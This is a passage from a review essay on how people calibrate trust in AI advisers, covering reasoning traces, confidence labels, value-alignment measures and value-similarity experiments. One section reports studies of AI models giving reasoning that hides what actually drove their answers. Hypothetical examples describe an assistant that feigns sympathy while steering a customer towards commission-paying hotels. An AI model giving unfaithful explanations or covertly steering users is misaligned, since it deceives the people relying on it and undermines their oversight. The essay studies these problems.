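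The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the model's answers. Each of the other four also saw either the model's full reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards, or arguments for and against the answer. The acceptance rates given below for wrong answers are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

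| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning traces raised people's acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only two. People who saw the traces judged the same number of answers correctly as people who saw arguments on both sides. These figures don't fully support the researchers' conclusion that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

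The two groups differed mainly in how readily they accepted an answer, and whether it is better to accept more or fewer answers depends on how often the AI is right. If the acceptance rates stayed the same and the AI were right nine times in ten, people would judge 73 per cent of answers correctly with the trace and 66 per cent with both sides. If it were right three times in ten, they would judge 54 per cent correctly with the trace and 57 per cent with both sides. But the groups were so small that even the gap between 54 and 60 per cent in the table could easily be due to chance.

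The summaries matter most for ordinary users, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show summaries instead of full traces. Summaries were less helpful than full traces for recognising right answers. Participants also rated traces and summaries as the least helpful ways to understand how the model had reached its answer.

People may also judge an AI's reasoning by its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed people reasoning that contained errors. Their trust depended most on whether they agreed with the model's final answer, and those who agreed were less likely to notice the errors. This complicates a suggestion in *The Role of Ethical and Trustworthy AI Teammates in Enhancing Team Performance* (2025), a review of 37 papers, that AI teammates should adapt their explanations to the situation because people may not need one when they agree. If the person and the AI have made the same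 mistake, an explanation might be the only way to discover it, but the person has little reason to read it.

People can check some kinds of disclosure more easily than an argument. Palod and colleagues describe an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. But according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, citations can raise trust even when they barely support the answer. Designers can also make people think before they accept advice, which may reduce over-reliance but takes more effort.

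No known method improves appropriate reliance in every setting. In Raees and Papangelis's review of experiments, seven studies that tried to improve it reported a positive effect, five a negative effect and six no clear effect.

### When an AI says how sure it is

Uncertainty should be the most useful thing for an AI to disclose, since it bears directly on whether to follow the advice. The experiment with uninhabited vehicles also tested this. About half the students saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. They knew these labels meant 90 per cent and 60 per cent confidence, and the program was right about that often.

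Students who saw the labels followed the program less when it was only somewhat confident, so they rejected more of both its wrong and its right recommendations. Overall, they did no better than students who saw no labels, and they didn't trust the program more.

The labels were of so little use because even the less confident recommendations were right more often than not. A student with no other information should therefore have followed every recommendation, and would have been right 75 per cent of the time. Rejecting every "somewhat confident" recommendation would have reduced that to 65 per cent. Students could still have used the labels to decide which recommendations to check more carefully, but the fuller display was no more useful when confidence was low.

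In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft benefited from knowing how confident an automated adviser was. Its low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, so pilots could improve their decisions by doing the opposite. A confidence rating changes what a person should do only if it is low enough to make another option better, or if the person can check the advice another way.

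Palod and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues found that showing an AI's confidence scores calibrated people's trust but did not make their decisions more accurate, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. They had calibrated trust without appropriate reliance, like the worker whose robot was right seven times in ten.

A language model's stated confidence may also be wrong. Xiong and colleagues found that models were often overconfident, particularly about specialised knowledge. Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated a language model's accuracy when they read its default explanations. A worker who hears "probably safe" from an overconfident robot may therefore underestimate the risk.

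### Claims about honesty, fairness and priorities

An AI can also try to show integrity through its explanations. In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024) had 160 people estimate the calories in plates of food with help from an AI agent. The agent's explanations emphasised honesty about what it could do, transparency about how it reached its estimate, or fairness, by pointing out possible biases in its data or method.

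People's trust was appropriate more often when the agent pointed out possible biases, probably because these warnings showed them where an estimate might go wrong, whereas statements about honesty mainly described the agent. But their stated trust grew and recovered better when the explanations emphasised honesty. A designer who looked only at trust ratings would therefore have chosen the honesty explanations, even though the bias warnings led to appropriate trust more often.

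Unlike claiming integrity, stating priorities should raise some people's trust and lower others'. If the robot announces that it treats a burn as equal to 30 lost minutes, a worker who sees burns the same way has a reason to follow its advice, and one who considers them three times as bad has a reason to be careful. An experimenter who averaged the two workers' responses might conclude that the announcement had no effect. To detect the effect, researchers also have to measure participants' own priorities.

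Sometimes people care less about how a system works than about who made it and why. Atf and Lewis describe a project by Cech and Wagner in which residents of a Vienna district helped design a tool that showed their carbon footprints. Residents appreciated the detailed explanation of the calculations, but it made little difference to their experience or to whether they meant to use the tool. They trusted it largely because they believed it was made by researchers rather than a company seeking profit. This reason for trust is close to what Lee and See meant by "purpose".

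AI developers now publish long documents about the values they want their models to have, such as OpenAI's "Model Spec" and Anthropic's "constitution" for its Claude models. Both describe how a model should behave and what should come first when demands conflict. Anthropic's 2026 version, for example, generally puts being "broadly safe" ahead of being helpful, where "safe" mainly means not undermining human oversight of AI. A rescue worker who read only the word "safe" might reasonably think the model would put protecting him from burns first.

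Even a careful reader of a developer's published document about its AI's values gets direct evidence only of the values the developer intends. In their review of AI trustworthiness, Mehrotra and colleagues use the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's distinction between intended values, which designers aim for; embodied values, which they succeed in building into a system; and realised values, which appear in its actual effects. Testing is needed to find out whether training has instilled the intended values and whether the system still acts on them when people use it.

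None of the experiments described here tested whether reading such a document changes people's trust in a model. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a summary of the document or a neutral text, then have everyone work with the same model on questions it sometimes gets wrong. If the summary raised acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, it would be increasing trust without helping people tell which answers to accept. Most users will probably never read these documents, so the documents may affect trust more through journalists, auditors and regulators who compare them with what the models do.

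### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

The strongest reason to be wary of explanations is that an AI's stated reasons may have little to do with how it produced its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that led to the output. An unfaithful explanation can be sensible, and the answer can be right, but the explanation won't help anyone predict what the AI will do next time.

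In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the correct option was always (A). The models then became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified their choice with reasons that didn't mention the pattern.

Models that reason at length before they answer have the same weakness. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions. In the cases where a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. Palod and colleagues also cite experiments in which models reached correct answers even though their reasoning traces made no sense to a reader.

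Users have difficulty noticing unfaithful explanations. Palod and colleagues report that in a study by Sharma and colleagues, people who saw a single explanation rated answers equally trustworthy whether or not the explanation was faithful. A rise in trust after an explanation is therefore not evidence that the explanation was faithful.

Even faithful explanations don't always help people catch an AI's mistakes. The bar graphs in the experiment with uninhabited vehicles showed the program's real calculations, including its mistakes, but students still didn't reject more of its wrong recommendations. A faithful explanation can expose an error, but people still have to look for it and recognise it.

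Disclosure can be useful even when nobody knows whether it reflects the AI's actual reasoning, provided that people can check it against something else. If the robot reports that there is no gas, the worker can check his own meter, and the reading is useful whether or not gas affected the robot's recommendation. If the robot says it will search the ground floor first, he can see whether it does.

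He can test its stated priorities in a similar way, by comparing them with its advice. If a robot says a burn is as bad as losing 30 minutes, it should recommend taking five minutes to put on gear only when it estimates the chance of fire is above one in six. If it recommends the gear at several doors where it reports a one in ten chance, either it is using other priorities or it isn't acting on the chances it reports. He can't tell which, but in both cases he shouldn't rely on what it said to predict its advice.

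## How can shared values between a person and an AI be measured?

A worker can check whether a robot's advice is consistent with its stated priorities, but he also needs to know how close those priorities are to his own. Researchers can measure this by comparing the person's and the AI's answers to a values questionnaire, comparing how much weight each gives to different priorities when making choices, or asking the person whether the AI understands and acts on what matters to them.

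### What researchers mean by "values"

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values. Preferences stood in for values in 82 per cent of the papers, usually in the form of a rater's choice between two answers to the same prompt. And 91 per cent didn't specify a group of people whose values the AI should follow.

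These percentages are rough. At least two of the researchers read each paper, and they agreed about 75 per cent of the time on the question about definitions. If two readers had each answered "no" to a random 79 per cent of the papers, they would have agreed 67 per cent of the time by chance. Smart and colleagues also drew their sample from papers that cited four well-known ones, three of which are about training AI on human feedback, so the sample was bound to lean towards preferences. Still, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and similarly called the definitions of value alignment "diverse and often shallow", when papers defined it at all.

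A person's preferences are weaker evidence of their values than they seem. Someone who picks the cheaper of two hotels may value thrift or may be short of money this month, and the two explanations predict different choices after payday. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), point out that the main methods for training AI on human choices assume that a reward function (a formula that scores outcomes) captures people's preferences well.

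### Comparing value profiles

Psychologists have measured people's values for decades. Shalom Schwartz, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, identified ten values that people recognise across cultures: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* arranges them in a circle, with compatible values, such as security and conformity, next to each other and values that tend to conflict, such as security and stimulation, on opposite sides.

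Schwartz's *A Repository of Schwartz Value Instruments* presents four questionnaires based on his theory of values, three of them versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The Portrait Values Questionnaire briefly describes people, such as someone who thinks it important to live in secure surroundings, and respondents rate how much each person is like them. The 40-item version, reproduced in Carepatron's *Portrait Values Questionnaire*, offers six answers from "not at all like me" to "very much like me". A shorter version is part of the European Social Survey, whose *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) justifies including it on the grounds that surveys usually asked about attitudes in particular areas, such as religion or work, and missed the broad motives behind them.

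A researcher can compare a person's values with an AI's by giving a language model the same questionnaire the person answered. Suppose a worker's average ratings for security, benevolence, achievement and stimulation are 6, 5, 3 and 2, and the model in his robot produces 5, 4, 2 and 1. The model's ratings are all one point lower, but their order and the gaps between them are the same. Values in Schwartz's theory are relative priorities, so researchers usually subtract each respondent's own average before comparing profiles, which makes these two identical.

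If nearly everyone puts benevolence above power, almost any two value profiles will look alike, so even a perfect match may mean little. To find what a particular worker and robot have in common, a researcher would also have to subtract the average person's profile from both. The ten value scores can also be hard to tell apart. Knoppen (2009), in *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values*, notes that early statistical tests found too much overlap between them, although she suspected that the values themselves were not the cause.

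A language model's answers may also be a poor measure of its values, because a model has no surroundings to feel secure in and may not act on what it writes. Shen, Clark and Mitra found in 2025 that models often selected actions that did not match the values they stated.

### Comparing weights and choices

Reward weights show trade-offs that a value profile doesn't, such as how many minutes a worker who puts security first would give up to avoid a burn. Researchers can estimate these weights from a person's choices, by methods described later, and compare them with the weights in the robot's software.

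Sanneman and Shah (2023), in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, studied how to score such a comparison. In her doctoral thesis, Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, describes four metrics designed for cases where nobody can read the person's true reward function directly. She tested them on people and used factor analysis, which looks for groups of measures that rise and fall together. Two components emerged:

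- **Feature alignment** is how similar the person's reward features (the things that count, such as burns and minutes) and weights are to the agent's.
- **Policy alignment** is how similar their policies are for a given reward function. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation.

The rescue robot example shows that how closely a robot's weights match a person's can differ from how closely its choices match. As before, the gear takes five minutes and the worker considers a burn as bad as losing 100 minutes, so he wants the gear whenever the chance of fire is above one in 20. The table compares him with three invented robots. The last column gives the average loss, judged by his priorities, from following the robot instead of his own rule.

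| Robot | Chance of fire at each door | Same choice as the worker? | Average loss per door |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a burn equals 30 minutes | 1 in 100 or 1 in 3 | Always | None |
| A: a burn equals 30 minutes | 1 in 10 | Never | 5 minutes |
| B: a burn equals 90 minutes | 1 in 19 | Never | 16 seconds |
| C: a burn equals 100 minutes, but its sensor halves the chance of fire | 1 in 15 | Never | 1 minute 40 seconds |

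Researchers have to choose test cases well because, as Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein point out in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, several reward functions can fit the same observations. Robot A's weights are far from the worker's, but nobody would notice the difference on a street where every building is either almost certainly safe or obviously dangerous. One door with a one in ten chance of fire would reveal more about robot A than a hundred easy ones. *Value Alignment Verification* (2021) formalizes the problem of efficiently testing whether a robot's values match a person's.

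Robot B has nearly the right weights but disagrees with the worker at every door, because all the doors fall in the narrow gap between their two rules. A simple count of disagreements would rate it as badly as robot A at the one in ten doors, though its mistakes do him almost no harm. Robot C has exactly his weights, but its faulty sensor leads it to give advice he would reject. This is a failure of ability, so changing its priorities would be the wrong repair.

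### Asking the person

Most users can judge an AI only by what it does, because they will never see its weights. Perceived value alignment is a person's judgement that the AI understands and acts on what matters to them. The obvious way to measure it is to ask people whether they think the AI does this.

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had people chat casually with an AI, then asked them about its attempts to extract their values from the chats, reply as they would, and explain its understanding of their values to them. In one illustration, the model replied that a user hadn't voted because the user had complained about politics and a boring job on election day. The user can tell immediately whether such a guess is right. Participants also filled in a version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which provided a baseline separate from their impressions of the AI.

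### Why the same pair can score high and low

Comparing the value profiles of a person and an AI can miss disagreements about how those values apply to a particular case. Suppose a professor and her AI email assistant have identical profiles, with benevolence a little above conformity. A student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The assistant finds that the professor has refused such requests before, so it politely refuses this one. She would have granted it, because she thinks an emergency this serious outweighs the rule. Comparing the choices each would make could reveal this disagreement if the test cases included a serious emergency.

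A person may give an AI a poor rating even when its weights match theirs. In the Beta model, a robot with the worker's exact priorities can still lose his trust when its cautious advice slows him down and no fire turns up. He may then report that it doesn't share his priorities. A person may also give a high rating to an AI that doesn't share their values. For example, a travel assistant can sympathetically repeat a customer's worries about money while steering her towards hotels that pay commission, and she may rate it highly until she sees the bill.

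Weights and choices are better evidence of what an AI will do than a person's impression of it, but that impression is probably closer to the cause of the person's trust, however wrong it is.

### Building a questionnaire from 1,429 statements

Until recently, researchers who asked about perceived alignment mostly wrote their own questions. In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) set out to replace these with a tested questionnaire, the Perceived Value Alignment Scale. They define perceived value alignment as the extent to which a person sees an AI's values, goals and preferences as congruent with their own after interacting with it and observing its behaviour.

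| What the researchers did | Statements left |
|---|---|
| Collected statements from 79 publications on human-AI teamwork, shared understanding and related topics | 1,429 |
| Removed repetitive and irrelevant statements, and those that suited only one kind of system | 274 |
| Kept those that seven experts rated, on average, above the midpoint for relevance | 106 |
| Had about 600 people rate an AI in one of six scenarios, and kept the statements that fell clearly into one of two groups | 15 |
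| Tested these on new people, then dropped one redundant statement and one that fitted poorly | 13 |

Hegemann and colleagues used their judgement in sorting the statements into two groups. One standard rule gave eight groups and another gave six, but they chose two because a graph of the groups' strength fell steeply after the second. They also discarded 56 statements that belonged partly to both groups, which makes the questionnaire tidier but also makes the two groups look more separate than they were in the full list.

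People rate 13 statements about the AI from 1 to 5. Eight measure value understanding, for example that the AI "can put itself in my shoes" or "knows why I prefer a certain action". The other five measure value manifestation, which is whether the AI's actions and their results reflect what the person wants. One of these is that the AI "led me away from what I wanted". The overall score is the average of the two group scores.

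The two-group model fitted the second sample well. Its comparative fit index was .969, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least .95. Its approximation error (RMSEA) was .058, where 0 is perfect and about .06 is good. People also answered consistently within each group of statements, with reliabilities of .89 for understanding and .91 for manifestation. But the researchers used this same sample to choose the last two statements to drop, so the final 13 still need to be tested on a new sample.

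A bigger worry is that the two groups may only reflect the wording, as they may on Jian's scale. All eight understanding statements are favourable to the AI, and all five manifestation statements are unfavourable. The first version of the manifestation group contained one favourable statement, about being able to influence the AI's decisions, and it was the one that fitted poorly in the second sample. This may be because of its favourable wording or because it was about something else. A version with favourable and unfavourable statements in both groups would show whether the wording explains the split.

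The paper's sample sizes are slightly inconsistent, though the gaps are too small to affect the results. The abstract gives 607 people for the first sample, but according to the text, 601 completed the survey and 518 remained after the researchers removed 88, which implies 606. For the second sample, the abstract gives 259, but according to the text, the researchers started with 296 and removed 41, which leaves 255. A starting figure of 300 would explain both the 259 and the 225 people in the comparison with trust, for which the researchers removed 75.

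### How different is it from trust?

Hegemann and colleagues also gave the 225 people Körber's trust questionnaire. Total trust correlated at .64 with value manifestation and .60 with value understanding. People answered both questionnaires in one sitting, so common-method bias probably explains part of both correlations.

With correlations this high, the new scale might just be measuring trust. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio tests for this by dividing the average correlation between statements on different scales by the average correlation between statements on the same scale. If the ratio is close to 1, statements about alignment correlate with statements about trust about as strongly as they do with each other, and there is no reason to treat the two scales as separate. Hegemann and colleagues set .85 as the highest acceptable ratio, and the highest they found was .76. At that ratio,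 if statements on the same scale correlated at .60 on average, statements on different scales would correlate at about .46.

The scales aren't identical, but a ratio of .76 means they overlap a lot. The ratio is roughly a correlation corrected for random error, so the two scales would share more than half their variation (.76 squared is .58).

That highest ratio was between value manifestation and the part of Körber's questionnaire about reliability and competence, which means people's answers to the manifestation statements followed their opinion of the AI's competence more closely than any other part of trust. The researchers had predicted this, since both measures concern whether a system produces the results people want. But the result is awkward for a scale of shared values, which should be able to give a low score to a highly competent AI with the wrong goals.

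### Different values, or a bad job?

Hegemann and colleagues tested whether the scale responds to real differences by comparing two pairs of scenarios, each with a more aligned and a less aligned AI. After recruiting extra participants, they included ratings from 658 people. In one pair, a self-driving car either waited for oncoming traffic before turning left or made a risky turn. In the other, someone asked an AI travel agent for a budget trip to London, and the agent either planned a trip to London, England, or chose London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. The table shows the differences between ratings, measured in standard deviations.

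| Contrast | Value manifestation | Value understanding | Whole scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful car against risky car | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| London, England against London, Ontario | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.83 |

These are clear differences, mostly large for manifestation and smaller for understanding. But a travel agent that sends a customer to the wrong continent has made a mistake about geography, and it may still value her comfort, savings and safety exactly as she does. Ignoring the budget is closer to a difference in priorities, though it could also be carelessness. Because the same version did both, we can't tell which one lowered the ratings. The risky car is just as ambiguous, since its software may have given too little weight to safety or misjudged the gap in the traffic, like robot C with its faulty sensor.

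The wording of the statements doesn't help people tell the two apart. None of the 13 mentions values. One is that the outcome didn't match what the person had aimed for, which could describe either an honest mistake or a conflict of priorities. Another is that the AI understands the world around us, which sounds like a test of knowledge. Even a high score for understanding wouldn't show that the AI shares a person's values, since a good con artist also understands why his victims have the preferences they do.

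Participants also only watched videos or read text, although the definition refers to people who have interacted with the AI. They had to say whether they were disappointed by how it interpreted "my input", even though they had given it none. Hegemann and colleagues acknowledge that the scale needs testing with working systems. They also didn't measure participants' own values, so "aligned" meant aligned with what the researchers assumed everyone would want. That assumption is reasonable for avoiding a crash, but less so for a cautious turn that delays an impatient passenger.

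Their definition covers goals and preferences as well as values, and a user whose trip is ruined may not care which of them the agent got wrong. But the distinction matters for research on trust, because decades of studies have found that people trust competent machines more. If a score for perceived alignment partly measures competence, it will correlate with trust even if shared values have no effect.

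A better test would vary competence and priorities separately. Researchers could find out what participants care about when they travel, then have each participant plan a trip with one of four agents. Two agents would pursue the participant's priorities, and two would seek commission from expensive hotels. In each pair, one agent would be competent and the other would make honest mistakes, such as booking the wrong dates. On a scale of shared values, the error-prone agent that pursues the participant's priorities should score higher than the competent agent that seeks commission, provided participants can see enough to tell them apart. Both will probably score low on the manifestation statements.

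An even simpler study needs only one agent. Researchers ask it to plan a trip without stating a budget, and it produces a cheap, slightly uncomfortable itinerary. They show this itinerary to people who love a bargain and people who love comfort. The agent's competence is the same for both groups, so if the bargain lovers rate it as better aligned, the difference must come from what the groups value.

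Hegemann and colleagues want the scale mainly for AI systems that will act in situations no study can cover, so researchers could give the participants with the four agents a second task. An agent that confused two dates may choose the right hotel next time, but one that chases commission will go wrong again. Participants could rate the agent after the first trip, and researchers could then record how many of its decisions they approve of on a different kind of job, such as dividing a household budget. If the alignment rating predicted those approvals better than a competence rating did, the scale would be measuring something that a competence questionnaire misses.

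## Do people trust an AI more when its values resemble theirs?

The idea that people trust those who share their values predates AI teammates. Much of the evidence comes from research on how the public judges companies and government agencies that manage risky technologies.

### Trusting an agency that nobody can check

In 1995, Earle and Cvetkovich proposed that people trust those who share the values they consider important for the issue in question. Researchers call this theory salient value similarity. For example, someone who lives near a nuclear power station can't inspect the reactor or judge its engineers' competence, but can still form an opinion about whether the operator puts safety before profit. "Salient" means that only values relevant to the issue count, so the resident needn't care whether the operator shares his respect for tradition.

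In *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000) tested the theory by surveying students at the University of Zürich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. They defined social trust as a willingness to rely on the people responsible for decisions about technology, medicine or public safety. In their model, shared values raise trust, and trust makes a technology's benefits seem larger and its risks smaller. The model fitted the students' answers very well. The link between perceived risks and perceived benefits also weakened once the researchers took trust into account, as expected if trust affects both.

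This theory gives little weight to past performance. *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model* (2003) therefore proposed two separate reasons to cooperate. People trust another party when they judge that it would act as they would, and their confidence in it comes from how it has performed. The researchers tested this by asking a random sample of 1,313 Swiss citizens about electromagnetic fields near their homes. After minor changes, the model fitted well, and both trust and confidence affected people's willingness to accept the fields.

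"Trust" has a narrower meaning in that model than in the definition by Mayer and colleagues, which includes expectations about ability. But the distinction between trust and confidence is useful for AI teammates. The Beta model, which counts successes and failures, mostly describes confidence. A worker might have great confidence in a robot that has searched 50 houses, but hesitate to follow it into a chemical plant. He can't judge much from its record in houses about how it will do in the plant, where its priorities could determine what it recommends.

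These surveys can't show that shared values cause trust, because a statistical model can fit the data well even if it has cause and effect reversed. People who already like nuclear power may trust the operator for that reason and then assume that it shares their values. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2006), in *Prior attitudes, salient value similarity, and dimensionality*, examined prior attitudes alongside value similarity in three British datasets on genetically modified food. To show that values cause trust, researchers have to change the values, which is hard to do with a government agency but fairly easy with an AI.

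### Five agents and a hostage

Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, tested whether people trust an AI more when its values resemble theirs. They recruited 89 people aged 22 to 32 through university mailing lists. Each participant filled in the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which was used to rank Schwartz's ten values for that person. The researchers then built five agents for each participant. One promoted the participant's two highest-ranked values, another promoted the values ranked third and fourth, and so on down to the lowest two.

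Participants imagined entering a building to rescue a hostage. Every agent said it had found traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear and a shield. The agents differed only in what they said next. For example, an agent built on the values of security and self-direction advised following protocol and handing the kidnapper to the police, then added that the participant could decide what equipment to take and how to handle the situation. Participants met the agents one at a time, in random order. After each one, they rated how similar its values were to theirs and answered questions from the Human-Computer Trust Scale.

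Participants trusted an agent more when they thought its values were more like their own. The Kendall correlation between similarity and trust, which measures how well two rankings agree, was .46. Ignoring ties, this means that in about 73 per cent of random pairs of ratings, the one with higher similarity also had higher trust. In a linear model, similarity accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in trust, but predictions based on it were still typically off by about one point on a five-point scale. Guessing the average every time would be off by about 1.2 points.

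Similarity was more closely related to benevolence (.47) than to "willingness" (.37), another part of the trust questionnaire. This fits Mayer and colleagues' suggestion that people see someone with similar attitudes as more benevolent. But the benevolence questions partly overlap with questions about shared values.

Participants also chose one agent to take into the building. More than 72 per cent chose the agent they had rated highest for similarity and trust, compared with about 20 per cent expected by chance. Of the 55 people who explained their choice, 42 per cent mentioned shared values and 23 per cent mentioned balanced advice. Choosing an agent is closer to behaviour than rating one, but nobody had to enter a real building, and participants may have chosen to match the ratings they had just given.

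### Why the hostage study doesn't show cause

The main problem is that the manipulation failed. Participants rated the agents built on their top two values as less similar to themselves than the agents built on their third and fourth values or their fifth and sixth. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore ignored which values each agent was built on and analysed only how similar participants found it. This reduced the experiment to a comparison between two ratings of the same agent by the same person, which risks common-method bias.

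Good advice could have raised ratings of both trust and value similarity. A participant who liked an agent's plan for reasons unrelated to values might trust the agent and also conclude that it thought as they did. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation could come from people judging the suggestions and scenarios consistently.

The 436 ratings in the analysis also came from only 89 people. Someone who rates everything generously will give all five agents high scores for both similarity and trust, which strengthens the correlation even if that person saw no difference between the agents. The data are public, so researchers could remove this effect by subtracting each person's average from their ratings. Chance is less of a concern, because a correlation this large would be significant even with 89 independent ratings.

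Mehrotra and colleagues think the manipulation failed because the scenario made some values matter more than others. Among participants who found the second agent more similar to themselves than the first, the first agent had most often promoted self-direction, universalism and achievement, while the second had most often promoted stimulation, benevolence and security. Someone may care more about universalism than security in general, but more about security when there is a kidnapper in the building. If so, the result supports the theory's emphasis on salient values. The researchers also suspect that participants sometimes read different values into the advice than the ones intended. This is plausible, since an agent could recommend protocol and then leave the decision to the participant.

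Alternatively, an agent that promotes security may give better advice in a hostage rescue, so even people who usually rank security last would trust it. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same security-minded agent and checking whether people who value security more also trust the agent more. All the agents had the same information about the building, but the researchers didn't analyse how competent participants thought each one was, so we can't tell whether agents that seemed similar to participants also seemed better at the job.

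### Machines that make the participant's choice

Ryosuke Yokoi and Kazuya Nakayachi, psychologists at Doshisha University in Japan, used a simpler method to study self-driving cars. They asked people what they would choose in a situation, then described a machine that made the same choice or the opposite one. The choice made the machine's values obvious, so participants didn't have to infer them from a few sentences of advice.

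An earlier paper by Yokoi and Nakayachi, *The effects of shared policy of medical treatment on trust* (2018), asked people to imagine medical care. It found that sharing a treatment policy raised trust in an AI, as it did with humans, though participants still trusted the AI less than the humans. The first study had 165 people. A second, with 139 people and better questions for checking the manipulation, mostly reproduced the results.

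The later experiments used dilemmas like the trolley problem, in which a person must decide whether to harm one person to save several. The utilitarian choice saves more people, while the deontological choice, as the researchers use the term, avoids deliberately harming anyone. In *Trust in Autonomous Cars* (Yokoi and Nakayachi, 2020), a shared utilitarian choice raised trust in the first experiment, but the next two found no evidence that a shared deontological choice did. *The Effect of Value Similarity on Trust in the Automation Systems* (Yokoi and Nakayachi, 2021) extended the work to medical AI. *自動運転車に対する信頼の規定因の検討*, Yokoi's (横井) summary of his doctoral thesis on trust in self-driving cars, describes all of these experiments and a later replication.

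| Participants | The dilemma | What most people preferred | Did a match raise trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 students | Car hits five people, or swerves and hits one | Swerve (about 80%) | Yes |
| 71 students | Car hits five people, or swerves and hits a woman and a baby | Don't swerve (about 80%) | No clear effect |
| 196 students | Same as above | Don't swerve (about 60%) | No clear effect |
| 270 students | Car hits two people, or swerves and hits one | Swerve (about 70%) | Yes |
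| 605 graduates | Medical AI treats one patient who is already there, or two who arrive later | Treat the first patient (about 80%) | Yes |
| 609 graduates | Replication of the woman-and-baby experiments | Not given in the summary | Yes |

These experiments are much better evidence of cause than the hostage study because the researchers assigned participants to a match or a mismatch. In the first experiment, however, about 80 per cent of participants preferred to save five people, so a car that matched them was usually one that saved five. People might trust such a car whatever they would have chosen themselves. Only about 26 of the 128 participants preferred not to swerve, and they were split into four groups of six or seven because the researchers also varied whether the driver was a car or a human.

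This objection does not fit the results of the larger experiments, with 270, 605 and 609 people, in which a match raised trust for both utilitarian and deontological choices. If one choice were simply better, it should have earned more trust from everyone. The replication with 609 people also suggests that the two unclear results were at least partly due to small samples, though Yokoi cautions that the effect of a deontological match may depend on the scenario.

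However, people can agree with a car about one decision without sharing its values. Students in one group generally wanted the car to swerve into one stranger, while most in another group didn't want it to swerve into a woman and a baby. Although the groups were different, students' preferences probably depended more on the details of the dilemma than on a fixed commitment to saving the most lives. Yokoi concludes that it would be difficult to make a car's moral judgements match its user's. In his summary, he doesn't say whether participants came to believe that the car shared their values, or how large the effects were.

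He also says that the experiments never compared the effect of moral agreement with the effect of safety or driving accuracy. The results therefore don't show how much moral agreement would matter to someone buying a car. They also don't rule out that agreement raises trust by making the car seem more competent, since a passenger who thinks the car made the right choice may also think it is a better driver.

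### When agreement isn't enough

Similar values may make people trust an AI more, but still less than they trust a human. Yokoi, Eguchi and colleagues asked 415 people to imagine a medical examination after which either a doctor or an AI prescribed medicine. People trusted the AI less than the doctor, even when the AI had learned which treatment they wanted and suggested it.

Some moral positions also seem to lower trust in an AI in general. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that people distrusted AI advisers that gave utilitarian moral advice. According to Digital Journal, people placed more trust in advisers that followed moral rules, especially in dilemmas about directly harming someone. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it in future. In the University of Kent's *People are wary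 of AI giving moral advice*, Everett says that trust depends on both the AI's accuracy and whether people are comfortable with its kind of moral reasoning.

That expectation of future disagreement may explain why one match has a limited effect. A worker who agrees with a robot at one door may reasonably wonder whether they agree for the same reason. Perhaps he wants to go in without the gear because he can hear someone calling, while the robot recommends going in without it because its designers give little weight to burns. If the building were silent at the next door, he would want the gear and the robot would still recommend going in without it.

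*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covers 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian, but they still tended to move their own judgements towards the AI's advice.

This general preference makes experiments on matching harder to interpret. If most people prefer an adviser that follows moral rules, and most also hold rule-based views, then on average people will appear to trust advisers who share their views, even if sharing views has no effect on trust. Researchers have to check that people with the less common view also trust an adviser who shares it, as Yokoi and Nakayachi were able to do in their larger samples.

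### Political opinions and party labels

Political topics are useful for these experiments because researchers can find plenty of participants on each side. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people in the UK gave their opinions, then spent three to five minutes discussing a topic with a version of OpenAI's GPT-5. Topics included higher taxes for the rich, research on animals and quotas for women in leadership, and the researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against.

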